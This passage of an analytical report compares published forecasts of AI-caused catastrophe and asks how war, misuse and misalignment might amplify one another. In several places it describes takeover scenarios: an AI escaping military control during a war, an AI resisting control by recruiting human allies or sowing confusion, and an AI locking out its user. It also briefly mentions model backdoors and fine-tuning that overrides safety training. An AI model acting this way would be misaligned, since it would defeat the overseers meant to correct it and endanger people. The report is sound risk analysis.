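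| Median probability of extinction | 78 superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| By AI by 2100, from the tournament | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The first row differs from the earlier figures because it includes only people who also answered the later survey. Hadshar concludes that assuming AGI more than quadruples the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk from AI by 2100.

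The conditional question, as Hadshar gives it, was about human extinction, without mentioning AI as the cause. Taken literally, the 1% includes extinction by nuclear war or pandemic in a world with AGI, while the 0.225% covers only extinction by AI. A fairer comparison for the 1% would be the same people's total for extinction without assuming AGI. Hadshar doesn't give that figure, but the median total for all the superforecasters was also 1%.

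If the two groups had the same total, the literal reading would imply that AGI makes no difference to the risk of extinction, which would be an odd view for people who consider AI by far the largest cause. More likely, many of them took the question to be about AI, or didn't compare their answers with what they had written in the tournament.

Under either reading, the condition is that advanced AI exists. Estimating amplification requires a different condition, that something has already gone wrong on another route. For example, the Institute could have asked for the probability that AI causes extinction by 2100, given a nuclear catastrophe by 2050.

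The published figures say very little about what the answer would have been. Superforecasters put nuclear catastrophe by 2050 at 1.83% and extinction by AI by 2100 at 0.38%. If one forecaster held both views, the two conditional probabilities would have to satisfy:

(1.83% × risk after a nuclear catastrophe) + (98.17% × risk without one) = 0.38%

If a nuclear catastrophe doesn't affect the risk of extinction by AI, that risk is 0.38% with or without one. If the risk after a nuclear catastrophe were, say, 5%, the risk without one would be about 0.29%, and the catastrophe would make extinction by AI 17 times as likely. Both cases fit the published numbers equally well. In principle, the risk after a nuclear catastrophe could be as high as 21%, if extinction by AI happened only in futures with such a catastrophe. It could also be zero, if the catastrophe destroyed the industries that AI depends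 on.

### How the forecasts have held up

Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. In the journal version of the results, Karger and colleagues report that four months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. They suggest that as the prospect of being proved wrong became more distant, people may have looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought. The participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme long-range forecasts, but not extreme short-range ones.

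The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* checks short-range forecasts on 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%.

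The experts' better record on AI doesn't show that their 3% estimate for extinction is closer to the truth than the superforecasters' 0.38%. The two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions, which also cover climate technology and weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended existing trends.

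Faster progress undermines one assumption behind the superforecasters' low figures, that AGI might well be a long way off. In 2022 they gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare by 2030 that AGI exists, while experts gave 9%. If the superforecasters who answered the later survey were now certain that AGI would arrive by 2070, their estimate would rise from 0.225% to about 1%, based on their conditional answers. They could revise it this way without reconsidering how much a war would add to the danger from AI.

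## Prediction platforms and later forecasting panels

The tournament's forecasts stopped in October 2022, but people on the forecasting site Metaculus can revise theirs at any time. Its Ragnarök series began in October 2018 and covers AI, nuclear war, biotechnology, nanotechnology, climate change and other possible causes of catastrophe. Forecasters estimate the probability of a global catastrophe by 2100, the probability that a particular cause is responsible if one happens, and the probability that a catastrophe from that cause leads to near-extinction.

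*Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, by the creator of the series, defines a catastrophe as a fall in the human population of at least 10% within five years. Near-extinction means that the population also falls by at least 95% within 25 years, which would leave up to about 400 million people alive.

### Multiplying the chain

*Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a comparison of forecasting sites from early 2025, reports 33% for a global catastrophe, 40% for AI as the cause if one happens, and 50% for near-extinction if AI is the cause:

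33% × 40% × 50% = 6.6%

The first two steps alone give a 13.2% probability of an AI catastrophe that reduces the human population by at least a tenth. A few months earlier, in about October 2024, Metaculus's forecasts for the three steps were 30%, 37% and 68%, which multiply to 7.5%.

The figure for AI as the cause has fallen since then. It was 27% in October 2025, according to the page for a related question, lbiii's *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (2024). It was down to 25% by June 2026. Combining that 25% with the early 2025 figures for the other steps gives about 4%, though this mixes forecasts made more than a year apart.

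This fall doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters think AI has become safer. The 25% is AI's share of all catastrophes, so it also falls when other dangers grow. In early 2025, AI accounted for 13.2 points of the 33% and everything else for 19.8. If forecasters had since added 20 points to everything else because they feared nuclear war, AI's share would have dropped to 25% with no change in the risk from AI. The share could fall while war was making AI more dangerous, as long as the other risks grew faster.

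All of these numbers are rough. The figure for near-extinction fell from 68% to 45% between about October and December 2024, while the number of forecasters on Metaculus rose only from 226 to 241. In early 2025 the middle half of forecasters ranged from 14% to 52% on the first step, 15% to 75% on the next and 15% to 87.5% on the last. Multiplying the three steps together gives 0.3% at the low ends of these ranges and 34% at the high ends.

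### A catastrophe with several causes

The AI question covers catastrophes "resulting principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)". If a misaligned AI takes over during a war and then kills most people, AI is probably the principal cause. The principal cause is less clear if an AI misreads a radar screen and starts a nuclear war, because the weapons would kill people directly. The question's title refers to an AI "failure-mode", which suggests a malfunction, but the wording about deployment could also cover a terrorist who deploys an AI that works perfectly.

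The question from lbiii uses a clearer rule, the "but for" test that the 2022 tournament applied to nuclear weapons. The war that began with a radar error would count. This test of causation is looser than "principally", but 76 forecasters put the probability at only 2% in October 2025. The endpoint probably explains most of the difference, since 5,000 survivors is a far more extreme outcome than 400 million.

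If every catastrophe has one principal cause, the figures for the separate causes can be added. The September 2023 figures add up to 12.7%, including 6.16% for AI and 2.86% for nuclear war. They are lower than the later figures partly because they were weighted more towards forecasters with good track records. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* instead treats the causes as independent, which allows for two catastrophes in the same century. Its stated totals, about 17% for catastrophe and 1.9% for near-extinction, don't match its updated table, where AI alone has a 3.39% chance of causing near-extinction. Recalculating from the table gives 12.2% for catastrophe and 3.7% for near-extinction.

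The half-point difference between 12.7% and 12.2% is the amount of double counting if the catastrophes are independent. The series' creator concedes that independence is probably the wrong assumption, because some catastrophes could make others worse. If catastrophes tend to occur together and the separate figures are right, the total should be below 12.2%.

### What the chain takes as given

At the second step, forecasters assume that a global catastrophe has happened, and at the third that AI caused it. They never estimate the danger from AI assuming that a war has happened, so the published figures can't show amplification, and neither could the 2020 survey's shares.

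The series comes closest to covering interactions between routes in its figures for nuclear war. Dividing the 0.06% for near-extinction by the 2.86% for catastrophe gives about a 2% chance that a nuclear catastrophe becomes a near-extinction. The same calculation for AI gives 55%. Taken literally, the 2% covers any cause of a 95% fall in population within 25 years, including an AI that exploits the devastation. It would then be an upper limit on how likely forecasters think an AI is to do this after a nuclear catastrophe. But they were probably thinking of famine and nuclear winter, and the definition may include only deaths that the war itself causes.

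Other conditional questions on Metaculus concern when the first general AI system arrives. In early 2025, forecasters put existential risk at 50% if it arrived between 2025 and 2030, and at 8% if it arrived between 2060 and 2100. An early arrival might be more dangerous because of a race between countries, but the question doesn't separate that from other reasons, such as less time for safety research.

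### A panel that did condition on war

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, calls this an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. For eight weeks the participants debated and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds about the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100.

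For each event, participants estimated how likely it was and how likely an AI catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated the risk without the event from those answers. Several of the events belong to the conflict or misuse routes:

| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance of the event | AI catastrophe if it happens | AI catastrophe if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War between major powers | Concerned | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% |
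| War between major powers | Sceptics | 2% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| China–Taiwan armed conflict | Concerned | 30% | 22% | 10% |
| China–Taiwan armed conflict | Sceptics | 25% | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Serious AI-enabled cyberattacks | Concerned | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Serious AI-enabled cyberattacks | Sceptics | 10% | 0.12% | 0.10% |

A war between major powers meant that at least two of the United States, China, Russia and the European Union officially declared war on each other and stayed at war for at least a year. Given such a war, the concerned group's median risk estimate roughly doubles and the sceptics' rises by about two-thirds. These are published figures for AI catastrophe given a failure on another route. The 2022 tournament had no such figures.

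The similar apparent doubling in the Taiwan figures is misleading. The medians with and without the conflict can come from different people, so their ratio need not describe anyone's opinion. Rosenberg and colleagues also measured how much each participant expected to learn from each event, allowing for how likely it was. For the median concerned participant, finding out whether a major war happened was worth about 2% as much as finding out whether AI would cause a catastrophe. For Taiwan it was worth 0.04%, even though that conflict was more likely. At least half of the sceptics who answered wouldn't have changed their forecast at all.

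### What the 40% includes

The 40% is the probability of any catastrophe caused by AI given a war, not just an AI takeover. A catastrophe counted as caused by AI only if more than 80% of a panel of researchers believed it wouldn't have happened without advances in AI after 2022. A war that destroyed civilisation with weapons only AI could have designed would therefore meet the condition and also count as the catastrophe. One sceptic, discussing a related question with similar wording, thought a nuclear war would probably count if AI had caused it by shifting the balance of power. The same sceptic found it hard to imagine a disaster before 2100, other than an asteroid strike, that wouldn't involve AI in a major way.

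The comparison also mixes amplification with shared causes. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants considered everything a war would reveal about the world as well as its effects. News of a war in 2029 might suggest that countries were already racing to build dangerous AI, and that race would raise the risk even if the war itself had no effect on it.

Calculating the total risk requires the probability of catastrophe in futures with a war, regardless of why it is higher in those futures. But someone deciding how much to spend on preventing war needs to know how much of that increase would disappear if the war were prevented, and the survey can't show that.

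The war question was also a "flash" forecast, on which participants spent about ten minutes. They answered another question, about two AI-caused disasters of increasing size before 2030, both quickly and after about an hour's work. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe after such disasters was 37% in the quick version, well above its usual level, and 17% in the longer one, below that level. Participants may have realised that such disasters would frighten governments into action, as Carlsmith expected of warning shots. More thought might have changed their answer about war as well.

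One sceptic argued that military rivalry might not add much danger, because companies would race to build advanced AI anyway and an isolated military system might help stop a misaligned AI that tried to seize power. In the wartime takeover, by contrast, the army's own system escapes control.

Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask for forecasts that assumed several events at once. A war might double the risk, and dangerous AI capabilities might also raise it, but the answers don't show the combined effect. In its summary of the project, the Forecasting Research Institute lists the correlations between such events as an open question.

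### Two definitions of a bad outcome

By the end of the project, the median estimate for AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics. Their medians were much closer, at 40% and 30%, for a wider set of outcomes over the next thousand years.

The narrow definition covered extinction and "unrecoverable collapse". Collapse meant that, starting before 2100 and for at least a million years, either the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars or the population stayed below 1 million. The wider set covered extinction caused by AI, through misuse, the AI's own intention or accident. It also included AI cutting the population to less than half its 2023 level, and AI leaving people in the median country with well-being below 4 out of 10. In 2020–2022 the median country was Bolivia, at about 5.7.

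The endpoint and the deadline both changed between the two headline results, but another question in the survey helps to separate them:

| Median probability | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow definition, by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| Wider set of outcomes, by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Wider set of outcomes, within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

With the deadline held at 2100, widening the definition raises the concerned group's estimate by 15 percentage points and the sceptics' by about 7.5. Nearly all the harm that sceptics expect from AI this century therefore lies outside the narrow definition. The gap between the groups grows from about 20 points to 27, but the ratio of the concerned group's estimate to the sceptics' falls from 167 to less than five. Extending the deadline then adds 5 points to the concerned group's estimate and 22 to the sceptics'.

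None of this measures interaction between routes. Someone who thinks misalignment, misuse and war never affect each other could still give a higher probability when a question covers more outcomes and a longer period. Survey participants also had to assume that nothing other than AI caused extinction, which excludes some futures in which AI and other dangers might combine.

In the wider survey, the balance between routes depends on the endpoint. The concerned group's medians for extinction by 2100 were 12% for AI acting intentionally, 3% for accidents and side effects, and 0.5% for human misuse. For futures where most people survive but live badly, its medians were 2% for this happening mainly because of misuse and 1% for it happening mainly for other reasons. The sceptics also gave misuse the higher figure for these futures, 4% against 2.5%. An estimate limited to extinction can therefore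 understate the share of the overall risk that these forecasters attribute to misuse.

### Conditional trees and later panels

The Institute's *Conditional Trees* study looked for early signs of human extinction caused by AI in a similar way. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 24 people, turned their suggestions into 75 questions, and asked eight superforecasters how each answer would change their estimate of the risk. The most informative event was AI causing large-scale deaths without an effective response. Other informative events included AI developers having to shut down a system that sought power, and AI systems cutting many people off from their money, their vote or the internet.

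Most of these questions are about warning signs on the misalignment route. One of the five most informative is whether pathogens capable of causing extinction become feasible, and either a terrorist or a misaligned AI could use such pathogens. This is closer to a shared cause than to a failure on one route making another worse. None of the questions that the study highlights as most informative provides an estimate of the risk of extinction from AI after a war.

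Metaculus opened ten questions from the study in August 2024, and versions of some also appeared on the prediction market Manifold. The Manifold question *Conditional on the following events* put the risk at 13% if revenue from deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, doubled every two years between 2023 and 2030, and at 5% if it didn't. Few people had traded on it. Fast revenue growth also isn't a failure on any route to catastrophe. Another of the question's conditions, AI systems taking away people's access to basic services by 2030, is closer to such a failure. As summarized, that condition doesn't specify whether the AI acts on its own or on a government's orders, so it could describe misalignment, misuse or both.

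Two other Metaculus questions concern what happens after a disaster. In October 2025, forecasters gave an 80% chance that the policy response would be insufficient if AI killed more than a million people before 2050. They also gave a 22% chance that extinction would follow within 20 years if the population fell below 400 million by 2100. A nuclear war could cause that collapse and an AI could then kill the survivors, but the question doesn't distinguish this from the survivors slowly dying of famine.

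The Institute has since turned to repeated surveys of expert panels and studies of how AI affects biological and cyber risks. A search for results from its 2025 and 2026 panels found no question about the probability of one route given another, and no newer version of the war question. The best published figures for AI catastrophe given a great-power war therefore come from at most 22 people, who spent about ten minutes on the question in the spring of 2023.

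## Personal estimates: what one person's number includes

Someone who publishes their own estimate can choose the categories and explain how the numbers fit together, but most people who give a p(doom) do neither. Toby Ord and Paul Christiano are exceptions. Ord published a figure for each of several causes along with a total, and Christiano divided his estimate by whether AI takes over and whether most people die.

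### Ord's causes and his total

*The Precipice* (2020) gives Ord's estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe, which he defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, in the next 100 years. Ord's figures in the table come from MichaelA's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* and from Hadshar's comparison with the 2022 tournament's results. The sum and the independent total are calculations from Ord's figures.

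| Cause | Odds | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other risks from human activity, such as dystopias and nanotechnology | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
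| Other natural risks, such as asteroids | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| **Sum of the causes** | | 19.0% |
| **Total if the causes were independent** | | 17.8% |
| **Ord's stated total** | 1 in 6 | 16.7% |

Ord's total is lower than both calculated figures, more likely because he rounded it than because he expects catastrophes to coincide more often than they would by chance. Any total between 15.4% and 18.2% rounds to 1 in 6. The independent total is within that range but the plain sum is not, which is weak evidence that he didn't simply add the rows.

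A gap of one or two points is almost no evidence about interactions, because the estimates for individual risks are so rough. Ord says each could easily be three times higher or lower. If the other causes stay fixed and independent, moving AI alone from 3.3% to 30% moves the total from about 12% to 36%. In a passage quoted in *Critical review of The Precipice*, Ord also says that the total depends heavily on the few largest risks, which are among the least understood.

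There is also no formula behind the rows for readers to inspect. *A critique of The Precipice*, which four people wrote for a contest in criticising influential work, concludes that Ord made plausibility judgments from intuition, general knowledge and expert opinion, but it praises his mathematical treatment of how risks combine. Under that treatment, removing a risk can lower the total by less than the size of that risk. With Ord's figures, if the causes are independent, eliminating AI risk would lower the total from 17.8% to 8.7%. The drop is 9.1 points rather than 10 because in some futures where AI would have destroyed humanity, something else would have done so anyway. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, who studied the effects of combining risks, agree with Ord's appendix that these effects matter very little when every risk is close to zero.

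### A risk factor without a row

The table includes nuclear war but not great-power war. Ord treats great-power war as a risk factor, something that makes existential catastrophe more likely without necessarily being one. *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* uses the term for anything that affects several other existential risks. A war between great powers could speed up the deployment of untested AI and encourage work on bioweapons, and those effects belong in the rows for AI and engineered pandemics.

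Ord has since explained how he estimated some of the smaller risks. For nuclear war, he assumed that a collapse of civilisation was about ten times as likely as direct extinction, but that humanity would have a 90% chance of recovering from a collapse. Direct extinction and collapse without recovery therefore each had a probability of about 0.05%. He added that he had not included the role of such catastrophes as risk factors. For instance, being on the brink of nuclear war could raise other risks even if nobody fired a missile.

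The total can still be right if the AI row averages over futures with and without a war. Suppose, as an illustration, that a great-power war has a 20% chance of happening this century, and that the risk from AI is 7.5% without one and 20% with one:

(0.8 × 7.5%) + (0.2 × 20%) = 10%

Ruling out war would then cut the risk from AI by 2.5 percentage points, which is 25 times the figure for nuclear war. The nuclear row, like war's share in the 2020 survey, would therefore be a poor measure of how much avoiding war would reduce the risk.

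Ord writes that the builders of an AI system might be trying to win wars or maximise profits, which is some evidence that he considered rivalry. How much this affected his estimate is unknown.

*A critique of The Precipice* describes a hypothetical argument between two people, one who would prioritise AI because it has the highest probability of causing catastrophe, and another who would prioritise nuclear war, partly because it makes humanity more vulnerable to other dangers. The critics found nothing in Ord's book that would settle the argument. The method illustrated above would settle part of it, but only for someone who had estimated the risk from AI both with and without a war.

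80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* points out that AI can also make war more likely. A forecaster who holds the chance of war fixed while estimating the effect of AI will miss this added risk.

### What Ord counts as unaligned AI

It is also unclear what the AI row covers. MichaelA lists five things it might cover, including AI that pursues its own aims, AI that obeys a malicious person, and AI that destabilises nuclear strategy as a side effect of doing its job. Ord concentrates on a system seizing control of the future, which he finds the most plausible AI catastrophe, but he also mentions deliberate misuse and a gradual shift to an AI-controlled world. His 10% could cover all of these, or he may not have estimated some of them.

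When discussing pandemics in his 2024 lecture *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord says that language models that help people make pathogens will increase the risk of bioterrorism unless developers remove those abilities. If he sorted risks the same way in 2020, his 3.3% for engineered pandemics includes AI-assisted ones, and quoting only his 10% as the risk from AI would leave them out.

Ord also says in the lecture that nuclear risk has risen since the book and climate risk has fallen, but he doesn't put new percentages on either. Russia's invasion of Ukraine brought nuclear powers closer to war than he had expected. If that tension is treated as a risk factor, it should also have raised his figure for AI, perhaps by more than his figure for nuclear war. He discusses the race to build AI as a separate change, which gives companies more reason to cut corners on safety.

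### Christiano's non-overlapping parts

Christiano's 2023 estimates are easier to break into parts. His 46% for humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building powerful AI is the sum of 22% for an AI takeover, 9% for most people dying in some other way, and 15% for everything else. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems govern the world and don't share human values or care much about helping people. He thought a takeover was bad in expectation but could happen without killing anyone.

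He also put the chance that most people die because of a takeover at 11%, half of the 22%. Powerful AI here means AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Within ten years of powerful AI | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takes over, and most people die because of it | 11% |
| AI takes over, and most people survive | 11% |
| No takeover, but most people die for another reason, such as war or terrorism | 9% |
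| No takeover and most people survive, but humanity ruins its future another way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

The takeover figures had no strict ten-year limit, but Christiano said almost all the probability fell within ten years. He also warned that his numbers had about half a significant figure, and that he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% another.

He classifies each catastrophe by who ends up in control. The first two rows include the wartime takeover from the start of this report and the coup in which an AI locks out the general who used it, because AI governs at the end of both. If the AI stayed loyal and the general ruled permanently, the coup would move to the 15% row. A nuclear war that started because an AI misread a radar screen would count toward the 9%.

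If a war killed most of humanity and AI then took over from the survivors, the outcome would not clearly fit any row of the table, because a takeover would have happened but most people would have died for another reason. Christiano called the 9% an "additional" probability when he added it to the 22%, so he presumably meant the two not to overlap. The case would then count once, as a takeover, but that would make the second row slightly wrong, since most people would not have survived.

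These rules make the parts add up, but the resulting breakdown doesn't show how often war and misuse contribute. For illustration, if war or terrorism played a part in a quarter of takeovers, the two would contribute to at least 14.5% of futures instead of 9%. The 15% row could include additional misuse, since a dictator with obedient AI might create a permanent dystopia.

More than half of Christiano's 46% comes from outcomes other than AI takeover, and he wouldn't describe all of that as risk "from AI". He thought AI might speed up technological change so much that something else killed people soon afterwards. Someone who shared all his beliefs but counted only catastrophes that AI causes directly could report a much lower number.

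### A reply that combines two routes

One person who replied to Christiano offered a rough calculation with separate places for takeover and misuse. It reserved 33% for futures that didn't fit any of the categories. Within the rest, misuse had a 10% chance of being existentially bad. If it wasn't, there was a 40% chance that AI would take over before anybody solved alignment. The published results, 24% for takeover and 31% for doom, match this order of steps:

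- **Misuse:** 67% × 10% = 6.7%
- **Takeover:** 67% × 90% × 40% = 24.1%
- **Doom by either:** 6.7% + 24.1% = 30.8%

The estimate counts takeover only in futures where misuse has not already caused a catastrophe, so the two routes don't overlap. Its weak point is the 40%, which may or may not average over cases where misuse falls short of catastrophe but makes a takeover more likely. A catastrophe that needed both misuse and misalignment might well be among the futures that fit no category, which make up a third of the total and count as neither doom nor safety.

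### Takeover within three years

In November 2026 Christiano, by then on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he began with what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems would be pursuing goals and making the decisions, and that a person would be as powerless to stop them as to stop the US military.

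Christiano put the chance of AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) gives a slightly different condition, that AI companies fail to take proactive steps. Either way, the 50% is an estimate of the risk without a slowdown. He hoped the actual risk was lower because governments might intervene.

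This 50% is close to his 46% from 2023, but that doesn't show that his view had hardly changed, because the 46% covered dystopias and wars as well as takeover and assumed that people would try to prevent them. The closest earlier figure comes from the discussion below his 2023 estimates, where he gave about a 50% chance of takeover by AI that humans build if nobody tried to avoid it, compared with 15% given realistic efforts. Ord's estimates also allow for people responding to the danger, and he would roughly double his total, to 1 in 3, if they carried on as usual.

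Comparing the periods the estimates cover shows the change more clearly. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano said the risk of a takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers went at full speed without precautions. Ten per cent is two-thirds of the 15% he gave in 2023 for the whole period until AI made human cognitive labour basically obsolete.

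All these 2026 figures are for one outcome, but other routes contribute to it. Christiano argued in the interview that AI companies should pause improvements to their algorithms until they could protect them from theft. Otherwise China could steal a powerful system, and a company that saw its own models going wrong could no longer risk slowing down. In this scenario, rivalry between countries makes misalignment more dangerous.

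He described another mixed case in his lectures, in which an AI resisting human control could recruit human allies or set people with conflicting goals against each other (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Ordinary people might not be able to tell whether the AI was responsible or whether a government or company was abusing it. Anyone applying an attribution rule during such a crisis would have the same difficulty.

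Christiano evidently had these interactions in mind when he gave his figures. But he didn't say how likely a takeover would be if the companies' security were good or if countries weren't racing, so it is harder to know how much the interactions contributed to his figures.

### Figures with less behind them

Public figures usually give less detail than this. The next table combines estimates mentioned earlier with Christiano's one-year figure and shows what each person specified in the quoted statement.

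| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Deadline | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.99% | Doom | None | None |
| Dario Amodei | 10% to 25% | Doom | None | None |
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | Human extinction | Ten years | None |
| Joe Carlsmith | "Double-digit" | Destruction of humanity's entire future | None | None |
| Paul Christiano | About 10% | AI takeover | One year | Misalignment |
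| Yann LeCun | Much less likely than nuclear holocaust | Doom | None | None |

A headline could report Amodei's, Hubinger's and Christiano's estimates all as "10%". Unlike Christiano's, Hubinger's estimate excludes a takeover that leaves people alive. Christiano's also covers a period one-tenth as long as Hubinger's. Amodei's could include a takeover whether or not people survive, as well as a dictatorship that uses obedient AI. None of the statements in the table includes a rule for combining routes.

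One problem with LeCun's comparison is that AI doom and nuclear holocaust can overlap. Someone who thought AI would start most future nuclear wars couldn't consistently call AI doom much less likely than nuclear holocaust. By AI doom, LeCun presumably meant a catastrophe caused by a rogue AI.

Hadshar lists an estimate of 0.0005% by 2120 from Fodor, a critic of Ord. Ord's figure for AI is 20,000 times as high. Fodor's *Critical review of The Precipice* estimates the risks from AI and engineered pandemics separately, so its low figure for AI doesn't by itself rule out a larger danger from the two together.

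A low estimate of the total risk from all causes limits the risk from each route and every combination of routes. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum guessed that human extinction in the next ten years had a probability of about one in a million. That guess could be wrong, but anyone who accepts it can't assign a higher probability to extinction by wartime AI over the same period. A high total constrains its parts much less. Yampolskiy's 99.99% is compatible with war contributing to nearly all catastrophes or to almost none.

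### Which numbers can go in an average

Readers can check Ord's figures and Christiano's 2023 figures for double counting, because both men published parts as well as a total. They can also check the reply to Christiano. To check for amplification, they would need to know how much more likely a takeover is after a war or a serious case of misuse, and none of these people gives that number. Christiano's 15% and 50% compare different levels of effort to prevent a takeover, which helps in judging precautions but doesn't isolate the effect of war. Readers can't make either check on a p(doom) published as a single number.

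Averaging such numbers makes the problem worse. Two people who both held Christiano's 2023 views would give different numbers if a journalist asked one for p(doom) (46%) and the other for the probability of AI takeover (22%). The average, 34%, is not an estimate of either outcome, and the two people would appear to disagree by a factor of two despite holding the same views.

Published lists have mixed answers to different questions in this way. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) gathered figures from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to over 90% for the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. It gave Christiano 10% to 20%, and noted that one of the other figures was an answer to "a somewhat related question". Using 15% for Christiano and 90% for Yudkowsky gives an average of about 33% for the six named people. Replacing the 15% with Christiano's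 46% raises the average to 38%, even if nobody's beliefs have changed.

A takeover estimate sets a minimum for the same person's total estimate of catastrophe over the same period. Calculating the total also requires the chance of some other catastrophe if there is no takeover. In Christiano's 2023 figures that chance was 24 out of 78, or about 31%, and including it more than doubled his estimate. He hasn't given an equivalent for his 2026 forecast. The 31% can't be used instead, because it covered the ten years after powerful AI arrives, while the new forecast covers one to three years from now.

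## Which interactions are left out, and which way they push

Among the published estimates, only the ten-minute forecasts about a great-power war give a figure for how a failure on one route changes the risk on another. Researchers have proposed many such effects, most of them supported only by argument. Some would make the total higher than a forecaster would guess by considering each route alone, and others would make it lower.

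### Rivalry and the time left for safety

In the best-known chain, which Carlsmith describes, developers who fear falling behind spend less time on safety. *Against racing to AGI* gives two reasons why the lost time matters. If a race doubles the pace of development, safety researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of systems before developers replace it. Tests for dangerous behaviour also lose most of their value if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a system fails one. Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need powerful systems to study, so slowing development would slow their work too.

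*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) turns this chain into an economic model. Labs compete for a commercial prize, a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stand to gain, and safety knowledge builds up month by month. Each lab bears only part of the danger its speed creates, so the labs move faster than they would under a rule binding them all. Gan fitted the model so that three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Under such a rule, the same progress would take 69 months in the model.

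The direction of the effect also depends on how the danger varies with capability. Gan assumes that three-quarters of it comes in the second half of the rise in capability, when extra safety knowledge helps most. If the danger came only from having AI systems in use, and were the same at every level of capability, slower development would raise the risk by adding months of exposure.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents a model in which competition pushes firms to invest more in safety, although it also reduces the profits that pay for the investment. Models alone can't show which effect is larger in practice.

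*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some evidence about how people behave in a race. Its 338 participants played a two-player game. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

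The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum would make players more careful, but players facing a 90% maximum were no more careful than players facing a 60% maximum. In exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose unsafe development just after their opponent had done so and when they were behind, though the second result was statistically fragile. Every player was in a race, so the experiment can't show that racing makes people less careful. The setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI takeover would hurt everyone.

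Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations of several trillion dollars, and needed a steady supply of better models to justify those valuations. This is good evidence that the companies had a motive to hurry, but it doesn't show how much safety work they have skipped.

Forecasters can also count rivalry twice. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, lists "competitive dynamics" as a separate risk with a 16.6% likelihood of catastrophic harm. Its definition describes a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems, so adding this figure to one for misaligned AI would count some of the same disasters twice.

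### War, breakdown and tampering

Conflict could also weaken the institutions that would otherwise notice and correct a misaligned system. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a loop in which damaged communications delay an emergency response, and the delay makes the damage worse. They cite a 2010 model by Buldyrev and colleagues in which failures spread between interdependent networks, but that model does not include AI. They also note that some interactions limit the harm, as when a spare supplier or an emergency procedure stops a failure from spreading.

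How much this matters depends on how fast a takeover would be. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that if a system is powerful enough to overcome humanity as soon as someone releases it, even healthy institutions can't stop it. War would then matter mainly by making the release more likely. If people hand over control gradually, institutions have years to object, so losing those institutions does more harm.

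Grey and Segerie say that misuse might cause misalignment by corrupting a system's training, but they give no evidence for this. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung support part of the chain by citing experiments in which a small amount of extra training overrode a model's safety training. Other researchers have hidden "backdoors" that change a model's behaviour when a particular trigger appears. But a model that a criminal has retrained to obey criminals is still a case of misuse. A misalignment catastrophe would also require the tampering to give the model aims that the criminal didn't want, and the evidence for that step is thin.

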